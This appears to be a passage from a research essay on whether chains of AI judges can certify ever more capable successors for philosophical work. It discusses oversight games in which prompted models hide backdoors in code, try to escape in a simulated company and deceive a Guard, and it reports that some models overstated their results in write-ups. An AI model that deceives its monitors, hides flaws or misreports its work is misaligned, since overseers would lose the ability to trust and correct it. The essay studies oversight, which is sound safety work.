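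People were inconsistent too. On a sample of the harder questions, their verdicts differed between the two orders on 33% of pairs, but different people judged each order, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement. When the models wrote one grading sheet per question and used it for every pair, their verdicts changed with the order 16% less often. This is weak support for the fixed grading sheets that philosophers might use in tier-by-tier certification.

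Consistency is not the same as accuracy. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), letting models reason step by step before comparing two answers made them more accurate but also more likely to contradict themselves. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models decide which homeless households and emergency patients should come first. The model with the fewest circular preferences within a run was never the most stable from one run to the next. The researchers also point out that their measures can't detect a judge that is consistently biased. A judge that ranked essays by length, for example, would have no circular preferences.

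*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) bears most directly on ethics because its data include choices from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. For every model and dataset, the model's contradictory choices didn't fit a single ranking with random errors, and neither the order of the options nor the wording of the prompt could explain them. A judge that switched between several standards would behave like this. If tier one is such a judge, its approval could mean that tier two met one standard on some questions and a different standard on others. People would have to find out which standard applied to which questions before they knew what tier two had passed.

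## How errors grow or are corrected over many tiers

Even if each tier usually picks a good successor, the chance of at least one bad pick grows with the number of tiers. Suppose each tier has a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, regardless of what happened in earlier tiers. The chance that ten tiers in a row get it right is then about 60%, and by fourteen tiers, at least one mistake is more likely than not. For ten tiers to have a 95% chance of all judging correctly, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

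A figure like 95% depends on the candidates as well as the judge. Suppose a judge passes every fit candidate and catches 90% of the unfit ones. If 50 out of 100 candidates are fit, the judge passes those 50 and 5 unfit ones, so 91% of the systems that pass are fit. If only 10 are fit, it passes those 10 and 9 unfit ones, so barely half are fit. The same judge's passes become much less reliable if fit candidates get rarer at higher tiers.

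The 60% figure assumes that the tiers' mistakes are independent, but judges with the same blind spots may all fail or all succeed. It also leaves out the reason for having many tiers, which is that small steps should be easier to judge than large ones.

### Small steps or few steps

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models both effects. It treats oversight as a game in which a more capable AI system, called Houdini, tries to get something past a trusted one, called the Guard. In nested oversight, if the Guard wins, this Houdini becomes the trusted Guard in the next game, against a still more capable Houdini.

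Each player has an Elo score, a type of rating that comes from chess. If the Guard's score is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal scores the Guard wins half the time, and with Houdini 400 points ahead it wins one game in eleven.

These scores measure skill at one game. The researchers also score each system's general ability. A system needs some minimum ability to play at all. Above that, its skill at the game rises in a straight line with its general ability until extra ability no longer helps, as happens in noughts and crosses. The slope of the line is the skill gained per point of general ability, and it can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

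Suppose both slopes are 1. Let *A* be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini, and let *D* be the gap between their skills at the game. If we divide the climb into *n* equal steps, Houdini's lead at each step is *D* − *A* + *A*/*n*. Every Guard has to win, so we multiply the *n* probabilities together:

P(all *n* Guards win) = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A* + *A*/*n*)/400))]^*n*

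Here are the results for a general gap of 500 points:

| Number of steps | Domain gap (*D*) of 300 | Domain gap (*D*) of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 65% |
| 3 | 16% | 66% |
| 4 | 14% | 65% |
| 10 | 3% | 49% |

In the middle column, the Guard has a 200-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, so it would win 76% of the time. In the right-hand column, the advantage is 500 points and it would win 95% of the time. Going from one step to two helps because each Guard faces a less capable opponent. But that opponent is still more capable than the Guard, so the Guard's chance of winning each step can't exceed 76% or 95%, however small the steps are. Beyond two or three steps, the extra chances to lose outweigh the benefit of easier games.

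More steps help only where the task favours the judge. With a general gap of 500, if *D* is also 500, the game favours neither side, and the chance of success is 5% with one step and less than 4% with two. A slight advantage isn't enough either, because two steps beat one only if the Guard would win at least about 66% of games against an equal.

Even when the game overwhelmingly favours the Guard, the best number of steps is limited. Engels and colleagues show that it approaches *A* × ln(10)/400, where *A* is the gap in points. That is about one step for every 174 points, or three steps for a gap of 500.

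Certification could still work over very many tiers if, as AIs become more capable, their ability to judge improves faster than their ability to deceive. Each tier would then be safer than the one before. If the chance of failure is 5% at the first tier and halves at each tier after that, even an endless series of tiers has about a 90% chance of never failing. If the chance stays at 5%, a long enough series is almost certain to fail.

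It therefore matters a lot whether the judge has an advantage over the author in philosophy, and how large it is. The judge often seems to have the advantage with counterexamples, and the author seems to have it when a long book leaves something out, but nobody has measured the slopes for either case.

### What the games measured

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes for four games between language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a harmful flaw that Houdini has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping. In Debate, the Guard judges two Houdinis who argue for different answers to a question.

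For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rate of oversight is 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. A more encouraging result from Debate is that, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

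The estimates have serious limits as evidence about a ladder. The researchers measured only single games and calculated what would happen over several steps. Their strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart, so the 400-point estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the tested range. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and they deceived the Guard because the researchers had prompted them to. None of the games involved philosophy, and the debates were about questions with known answers.

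Another assumption in the model is that a Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard once it has lost. A philosophy student does not become a good examiner by failing to fool one, and neither does an AI system.

### A ball in a bowl

Multiplying the probabilities treats every mistake as final. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the steps may depend on each other, so that errors build up or fade.

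Clymer hopes that errors fade from tier to tier. He admits that his plan looks like magic at first, because dividing a huge jump in difficulty into small ones doesn't obviously remove it. Each step might add a small error, and the total could be as bad as before. But he compares the systems' good behaviour to a ball resting in a bowl, which each harder task nudges. If the nudge is small, the systems find and repair whatever went wrong and the ball rolls back to the centre, but too hard a nudge pushes it out of the bowl.

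A simple equation makes this more precise. It is only an illustration, and Clymer doesn't use it. Let a tier's error be a number, with 0 for a perfect judge, and suppose that

error of the next tier = *r* × error of this tier + *s*.

Here *s* is the new error that each tier adds, and *r* describes what happens to the error it inherits. If *r* is 0.8, each tier repairs a fifth of it. If *r* is 1, the tier passes all of it on. If *r* is 1.2, the tier builds on its predecessor's mistakes and makes them a fifth worse. Starting from perfect human judges, with *s* = 1, the errors are:

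| Tiers | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |

With *r* = 0.8, the error levels off at 5, because each tier then repairs 1 of the 5 it inherits and adds 1 of its own. Without repair (*r* = 1), the error grows by 1 at each tier, and when *r* is above 1, it grows faster with each tier.

The human judges won't be perfect. If they start with an error of 20, the error after ten tiers is 6.6 with *r* = 0.8 and about 150 with *r* = 1.2. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Clymer is therefore about *r*. Yudkowsky's "garbage in, garbage out" is right if *r* is 1 or more. If *r* is below 1, a ladder can recover from bad first judges, although its error never falls below the level that *s* sets.

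It is hard to tell from the first few tiers which case we are in. After two tiers the errors are 1.8 and 2.2, a difference that would be hard to detect with graders who disagree as much as philosophers do. By the time the difference is obvious, people may no longer be able to follow the work.

The equation also leaves out the possibility that error starts to grow once it passes a threshold. Suppose each tier adds 1 point of new error. It also repairs a fifth of the error it inherits if that is below 10, but makes it a fifth worse if it is above 10, because the tier is then too confused to recognise its mistakes. Error could stay at 5 for dozens of tiers. If a new training method then added 7 points in one tier instead of 1, the total would jump to 11 and go on to 14, 18 and beyond. Redwood Research's Basin of Good Deference would have a similar threshold.

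### Chains of real models

Researchers have built short chains in which each model trains the next, though only on tasks where they could check the results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the OpenAI paper in which GPT-4 learned from a much weaker model, also tested training through models of intermediate size. This helped on chess puzzles, especially for the largest student models. It helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all when models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

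That result is discouraging because the last task is the most like grading essays. The researchers' explanation is that in chess, students learned well from a slightly weaker teacher but badly from a much weaker one. A larger gap didn't do this harm on the other tasks, so there was less to gain from dividing it into smaller steps.

Placing an intermediate model between a weak supervisor and a stronger model may also make deception harder. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that doing so reduced deception somewhat, perhaps because the intermediate model's knowledge covered cases that the weak model's didn't.

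Two experiments from 2026 had different results. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. That model then taught a larger one by scoring the larger model's own attempts word by word, and the larger model taught a still larger one. The largest model always did slightly worse when taught through a chain than when the smallest model taught it directly, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

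Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) got a better result with chess puzzles in *Trust Functions*. Their first teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, so they trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether an answer was right. They kept only the answers it rated most likely to be right, and about 95% of those were correct.

| Final model's accuracy | One direct step | Chain |
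|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Bao and colleagues) | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Chess, without the filter (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Chess, with the filter (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The filtered chain also beat a model trained on the same number of correct answers, which scored 40%. This is the best evidence here that gains can build up along a chain. But the network needed examples with known answers to learn which of the teacher's answers to trust. It still worked on new question sets of the same kind but got worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A filter for philosophy would probably need philosophical questions with known answers, and the ladder exists because we don't have enough of those. The filter was also biased toward easier puzzles, so a similar one on the ladder might keep the arguments about Aunt Dahlia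 and throw out the ones about digital minds.

The mathematics chain is useful for thinking about *r*. The smallest model got about 60% of the problems wrong, its student 47%, the next student 40%, and the last and largest model 23%. When the smallest model taught the largest directly, the largest got 22% wrong. The improvement therefore came from the students being larger, and the teachers in between added nothing. People who saw errors fall from tier to tier could easily credit the judges with an improvement that came from the new systems' size.

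Bao and colleagues also found that for models of given sizes, a student's error is nearly proportional to its teacher's. When a student's accuracy fell late in training, the score its teacher gave its work kept rising. The researchers could see the fall because they had the correct answers, which also let them choose each student's best version as the next teacher. Developers certifying AIs tier by tier would have only the judge's rising score to go by.

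### When mistakes breed mistakes

There is some evidence of *r* above 1 within a single long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes models that see their own earlier mistakes and go on to make more. It examines failed attempts from three tests of AI agents and estimates that 20% to 48% of the failures fit this pattern. It cautions that deciding which steps count as mistakes is partly subjective.

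Hiding the earlier work from each step could stop errors from carrying over, but *LEAD* (2026) found that when models carry out every step in complete isolation, they can't undo a local error, because no later step can see where it happened. Tiered certification has the same problem. If tier five reads all of tier four's reasoning, it may pick up tier four's mistakes, but if it sees only tier four's verdicts, it can't trace a bad verdict back to its source. As a compromise, tier five could reach its own view before reading tier four's reasoning.

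### Repairing faults that don't show

In philosophy, *r* depends on how many inherited faults a tier finds, how many of those it fixes, and how many new faults the rest cause. Suppose a tier finds 40% of its inherited faults and fixes half of those. That leaves 80%, so *r* is 0.8 if the remaining faults cause no new ones. But if every two remaining faults cause one new fault, *r* is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Philosophical mistakes seem likely to spread this way. For example, a wrong premise about which minds matter affects what a system thinks about fish, insects, digital minds and the settlement of space.

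Finding the faults is probably the hardest part. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise over time, and that repeated attempts correct errors well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology. Philosophical claims are harder to test than those of either field. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* calls having humans think about conceptual research "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation".

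Still, some philosophical faults are detectable. If the panel underrates the suffering of fish, the first tier may inherit this bias along with the principle that a creature's appearance doesn't affect how much its pain matters. A later tier might notice that the two seem to conflict. It would then have to decide which to change, and it could make its views consistent by concluding that fish hardly feel anything. Evidence about fish nervous systems might rule that out, so *r* is likely to be lower for questions that can be partly checked against evidence.

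More capable systems might also be better at rejecting their judges' mistakes. In the OpenAI experiment, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although the researchers had trained them all to imitate it. On language tasks, the researchers then rewarded students for being confident in their own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this let the student recover nearly 80% of the performance gap, up from about 25%.

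That result is promising for tier-by-tier certification because it suggests that a new tier needn't inherit all of its judge's errors. But those students had probably already learned a lot about the right answers in earlier training. A system with a mistaken moral view would become more confident in that view too.

Human philosophers gave up logical positivism without any way to check philosophical answers, but the logical positivists did not get to decide which philosophers could succeed them. In tier-by-tier certification, each tier decides which AI systems make up the next. Developers could lower *r* by requiring judges to pass some candidates that argue well against the judges' views, though this would also let in some candidates that are wrong.

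A single value of *r* may also obscure the most important difference between faults, which is whether judges can see them. Suppose tier one has 9 points of visible error, such as contradictions and bad inferences, and 1 point of error that no judge can see. With each new tier, the visible error halves and the hidden error grows by a fifth. Ignoring any new errors, the total falls from 10 to 2.6 over the next four tiers, then climbs back to 5.2 by tier ten, when almost all of it is hidden. The judges' records would still show steady improvement, because they would include only the visible error.

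## Would competent reasoners agree, and would agreement show truth?

Hidden errors won't show up in any one ladder's records, but people could look for them by comparing ladders. Suppose Kantians grade the first tier of one ladder, utilitarians grade the first tier of another, and neither group sees the other's marks. If the top systems on both ladders agree about digital minds, the first judges' opinions can't fully explain the agreement. Bentham's Bulldog would look for this kind of convergence between differently trained AI systems, and also suggests comparing methods, so an answer would be more credible if both the ladder and Shulman's plan reached it.

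This check works only if skilled reasoners tend to agree about philosophy, and only if they agree because they have found the truth.

### Why skilled reasoners might agree, or might not

Philosophers sometimes abandon a view together. Besides logical positivism, Bentham's Bulldog mentions average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average welfare. If ten people are in torment, each with a welfare of −100, adding ten more people at −50 raises the average to −75, so the view implies that adding these miserable lives improves the world. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both see that this is wrong, much as anyone who knows enough biology can see that evolution is true.

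The essay also argues that natural selection didn't favor ancestors who got Newcomb's problem right, but humans still ended up with some ability to do philosophy. If that ability came with a general capacity to reason, it might come with superintelligence too, however developers trained the system. But the argument depends on humans having found some of the right answers, and they still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

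Alternatively, an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and still disagree. For example, one AI system might accept the argument that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, that commercial fishing causes vast amounts of pain, and that commercial fishing is therefore one of the worst things people do. Another might be so confident that the conclusion is false that it rejects a premise. Both responses are logically consistent, so two systems that trust different intuitions might reflect for a long time without coming closer to agreement.

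### What philosophers agree about

The nearest thing to a test of whether competent reasoners would agree is whether human experts do. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
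| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% |
| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes 39%, take one box 31% |
| Which kind of ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

Most of the others chose another answer or none. On the last question, respondents could pick more than one theory. Deontology includes Kant's view, consequentialism includes utilitarianism, and virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do.

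Respondents agreed more on other questions. About 80% accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it. When asked which minds are conscious, 65% thought that some fish are and 35% thought that some flies are. As for future AI systems, 39% thought that some will be conscious and 27% rejected the idea.

Philosophers also seem to change their minds slowly. Among people who took both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for most views moved by less than two percentage points. Some people may have switched in opposite directions and offset each other, but Bourget and Chalmers think the results fit the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. They don't offer the results as a guide to the truth because they say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge to it.

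Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, compares philosophy with the hard sciences. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 problems for mathematicians. By the time Chalmers wrote, they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it.

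Part of the explanation, according to Chalmers, is that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without much difficulty, as in the argument about fishing. Rejecting an axiom of mathematics or the result of a well-replicated experiment is much harder to defend. So a good philosophical argument usually leaves both sides with more sophisticated versions of the views they already had.

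The most worrying claim for the ladder in Chalmers's essay is that the most able philosophers disagree about as much as the rest. If skill led to agreement, they should disagree less. But this is his impression, not a measurement, and the difference between a good human philosopher and a great one may be too small to show the effect. Chalmers leaves open that major progress becomes possible past some level of sophistication that nobody has reached. He also mentions a process like the ladder, in which people build beings more intelligent than themselves, those beings build others, and the eventual successors might answer the big questions.

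In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Daniel Stoljar thinks that philosophers have solved more problems than they get credit for. Descartes's argument that the mind can't be physical assumed that matter is nothing but extension in space. Scientists and philosophers later concluded that matter is something that fills space, so the argument fails as he gave it. People still debate the mind and the body, but Stoljar says they are now asking a different question, just as historians who have explained one war go on to ask what caused an earlier one.

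Critics call this merely negative progress. Stoljar replies that many philosophical problems consist of three plausible claims that can't all be true, so any solution must reject or modify at least one. That seems right, but it is less encouraging for people who want to use a ladder. A company that wants to know whether its AI system feels anything won't find out by learning that Descartes was wrong about matter. If human history is a guide, separate ladders might converge mainly on which arguments fail.

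### Could philosophers agree and be wrong?

Chalmers and Stoljar both assume that philosophers should want agreement. Smith (2024) objects in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that agreement is worth wanting only if it is a sign of truth.

The usual argument that agreement is evidence of truth rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. For example, if 25 judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 15% of the time.

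Smith argues that on many philosophical questions, we have no good reason to think that philosophers' chance of being right is above one half. People tend to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe, and more intelligent people do this about as much as everyone else. The conclusions a group of philosophers reaches therefore depend heavily on the beliefs it started with. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his contemporaries who studied at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of those who studied at Harvard rejected it. Scientists have the same bias, but experiments eventually force them to give up some of their mistakes.

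Smith thinks the danger is greatest on questions where people hold strong convictions before they study philosophy, such as how to live or whether God exists. Agreement on narrow, technical questions may be better evidence of truth. Unfortunately, the questions people most want to give to a ladder are mostly of the first kind.

AI systems have starting points too, which come from their training texts and their first judges' marks. But developers can train otherwise similar systems to start from opposite views, which nobody can do with philosophers. If a system that began by dismissing fish and one that began by caring about them both reached the same view, Smith's argument wouldn't explain their agreement. That is probably the best reason to compare ladders.

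Agreement could even be a bad sign. In the draft paper *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) imagines two communities of philosophers that are as large and long-lived as you like. Members of one broadly agree on the big questions and argue about the details, while members of the other never settle anything for long. It seems to Helton that something must be wrong with the first community, perhaps closed-mindedness, but that the second might be ideal. Helton argues that if this reaction is mistaken, it is probably because our methods are so crude that we can't see how any use of them would bring a healthy community to agreement.

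Helton acknowledges that not everyone shares the reaction. But a single ladder would look a lot like the first community, because each tier passes only successors that meet its standards. We would expect tiers nine and ten of the same ladder to agree whether or not they were right. And if Helton's other explanation is correct, human philosophers don't yet have the methods they would need to teach the first tier.

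### What the certificate would be about

How much agreement is worth also depends on what makes a philosophical answer right. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a certificate of competence means that a system tends to find them. Every person and every AI system could approve of its reasoning and be wrong. Agreement between separate ladders would still be valuable evidence, because the truth would act as what Chalmers calls "a sort of magnet for convergence". If systems started far apart and reached the same answer, that might be because the answer is true.

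In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that ethics, and perhaps other parts of philosophy, has no objectively right method. On his account, a lot of philosophy involves working out how to extend concepts we apply confidently in familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. People adjust their principles and intuitions until they fit together. When people ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, there may be several ways to extend their moral practices, none of them uniquely correct. They may still care that the extension is done their way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

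A certificate would then mean that a system extends our concepts in ways we would endorse. Teaching this might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics, so a system could reason brilliantly and still fail. Carlsmith imagines a system with a concept called "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with honesty and which the system extends by "schmilosophy". It might behave honestly wherever that matters, and he thinks this would often be good enough. The two concepts would differ mainly in strange cases, which the upper tiers of a ladder are supposed to handle.

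If Carlsmith's possibility is correct, agreement among AI systems means little unless people would endorse the same answer, because all the systems could share a slightly inhuman concept. The task does get easier in one way, because, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, moral truths are in principle verifiable if they are truths about what we would care about under certain conditions. In practice, nobody can let a person reflect for a thousand years. People who reflect in different ways might also reach different answers. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to whose wishes an AI system should follow, and he doesn't try to settle either.

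If moral truths are independent of us, a panel that gives little weight to the suffering of fish is wrong whenever fish matter more than it thinks, whatever its members would say after more thought. If ethics is about what people would endorse on reflection, the panel is wrong only if the relevant people would change their minds, and someone has to specify who those people are.

Some questions may also have no single right answer, even after reflection. A certificate could then mean only that a system reasons consistently, knows the main considerations and admits when several answers are acceptable. If ten systems all gave the same answer to a question with several equally good answers, their shared training would be a more likely explanation than the truth of that answer.

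The survey suggests that the philosophers who grade the first tier would disagree about which of these things they were certifying, even if they all signed the same certificate.

### Three judges who agree

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and yes and no are equally likely before anyone judges it. Three AI judges, each right 80% of the time, all say yes.

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer. If the judges decide independently, the chance that all three say yes is 0.8³ = 0.512 when yes is right and 0.2³ = 0.008 when it is wrong. The probability that a unanimous yes is right is therefore 0.512 ÷ 0.520, or 98%. If the judges are copies of one another, the second and third verdicts add no evidence, and the probability is 80%.

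Real judges are probably somewhere between exact copies and fully independent. Suppose three judges, each right 80% of the time, act as copies on 60% of questions and independently on the rest. The chance that all three are right is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.512 = 0.685, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.008 = 0.123. The probability that a unanimous verdict is right is 0.685 ÷ 0.808, or about 85%. Adding two judges to the first therefore raises the probability by five percentage points, compared with 18 if all three were independent.

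Adding more judges of this sort doesn't help. If ten of them all agree, the probability that they are right falls to 81%. Ten independent judges would seldom be unanimous, so ten who agree have most likely acted as copies of one another.

The main reason to expect AI judges to behave like this is that they share training, a concern Bowkis and colleagues also raise about safety research. For example, systems trained against the same reward model (an automatic scorer) inherit its biases.

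Bowkis and colleagues add that the dependence can be hard to find, because a group of results may be connected even when no two of them are. For example, suppose you toss two coins and place a third heads up only if the first two match. Any two of the coins look independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Someone who compared judges only in pairs could miss a connection like this.

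### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared mistakes on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

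| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but choosing models from different companies didn't remove the similarity. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

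Some of this overlap may not come from shared training. People who have never met can fall for the same tempting wrong answer, and the chance figures are calculated as if every wrong answer were equally tempting. But the cause matters little to someone relying on agreement, because the judges make the same mistakes either way.

A majority vote can therefore do worse than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have known which one without an answer key.

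Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

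*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people also shared mistakes, but considerably less.

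These "mistakes" are answers that differ from majority human opinion, so the models may sometimes have agreed on the right answer when most people were wrong. A philosopher comparing AI judges would find it even harder to tell a shared error from a discovery if, for example, the judges all disagreed with human experts about digital minds.

### Would more varied judges help?

An obvious response is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. They call it false agreement when two judges both accept a false claim. If the judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

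*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each judge's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The experiments had a similar result. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accurate judges matter more than varied ones, which is a problem for philosophy because people can choose varied judges but can't measure which ones are accurate.

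The researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. In the models' written answers, as much as 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and contradictions alone could show that at least 11% was false.

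This could work for some philosophical claims, but only where exactly one of two opposing claims is true, and people who think there is no single answer would dispute that. It also misses consistent mistakes. If fish pain matters, two judges who both accept that it doesn't, and both reject that it does, are wrong without contradicting themselves.

### Judges that favour similar systems

Judges also tend to approve of systems that make the same mistakes as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to difficult questions. They measured how similar the models were from their results on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama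 model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

The pattern wasn't limited to models from the same company. After controlling for each model's accuracy, the correlation between its similarity to the judge and the marks it received was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. So barring a system from grading itself or closely related models is not enough.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias that is more troubling for the ladder, where candidates are supposed to be stronger than their judges. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a model got credit for sharing the judge's mistakes and lost credit when it was right and the judge was wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

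Grading the reasoning could reduce this bias, because a judge can be persuaded by a good argument for an answer it would not have given. But a judge who finds a premise obviously false may never take the rest of the argument seriously. Neither experiment tested whether grading the reasoning helps, because the judges only had to decide whether answers were correct, on questions with known answers.

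Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on weaker models' answers, in 12 pairs. The strong model gained more when it differed more from its teacher, presumably because each had knowledge the other lacked. This is a reason to choose judges unlike the systems they train. But Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. If that continues, developers will have more trouble finding judges for the upper tiers that differ from the candidates.

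## Tests that could show whether a ladder works

Many disagreements about tiered certification concern things that people could measure, at least in fields where they already know the answers. Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI proposes several suitable tests and predicts that they will help developers compare training methods but not provide high assurance.

### Rediscovering known results

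One option is Clymer's test of whether a system can rediscover results that developers have removed from its training data. In a well-researched field like string theory, experts could judge how well the system progresses from an early, confused state of the subject. The test is relevant to Dai's worry that systems trained on philosophers' writing won't learn how philosophers come up with ideas.

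The test can mislead if the discovery leaks into the training data. Deleting the original paper isn't enough, because textbooks and lecture notes repeat the result. *InquiTree* (2026) compares how AI agents handle research problems from papers published before and after their training data ends. All but one of the models did worse on the later papers. They probably remembered some of the earlier results, though the later papers may also have been harder.

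If filtering proves too difficult, developers could train a system only on text from before a cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check such a system, using questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. Wrong answers about later events are reassuring only if the model can recall earlier ones, since a model that knew no history would also get them wrong.

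The examiners can leak the answer too. If they give a system the physics of early 1905 and ask why moving clocks run slow, they have already told it part of special relativity.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports a test of this kind. Models had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers had measured the gain, so they could tell that the models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so within months the test was no longer fully valid.

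A philosophical version would need a discovery that philosophers agree on. One candidate is Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which convinced most of them that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. Developers could train a system on text up to 1962 and ask it what knowledge is. But in 1948 Bertrand Russell had already described a man who gets the right time from a stopped clock, so the system might get credit for repeating Russell. Success would also show only that the system can refute a theory, and systems at the top of a ladder are supposed to do more.

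### Unpublished research

Unpublished work is less likely to leak. Redwood Research's Greenblatt and Stastny name two possible sources, MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. Both have unpublished conceptual research that may resemble the hardest work in a handover. Developers could test whether a system reproduces the findings or improves on them.

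This test would help show whether a system is ready for the conceptual part of a handover, but matching MIRI's findings is evidence of skill only if the findings are good. People who think MIRI is badly mistaken might count a match against the system. Researchers also leave some work unpublished because they have doubts about it.

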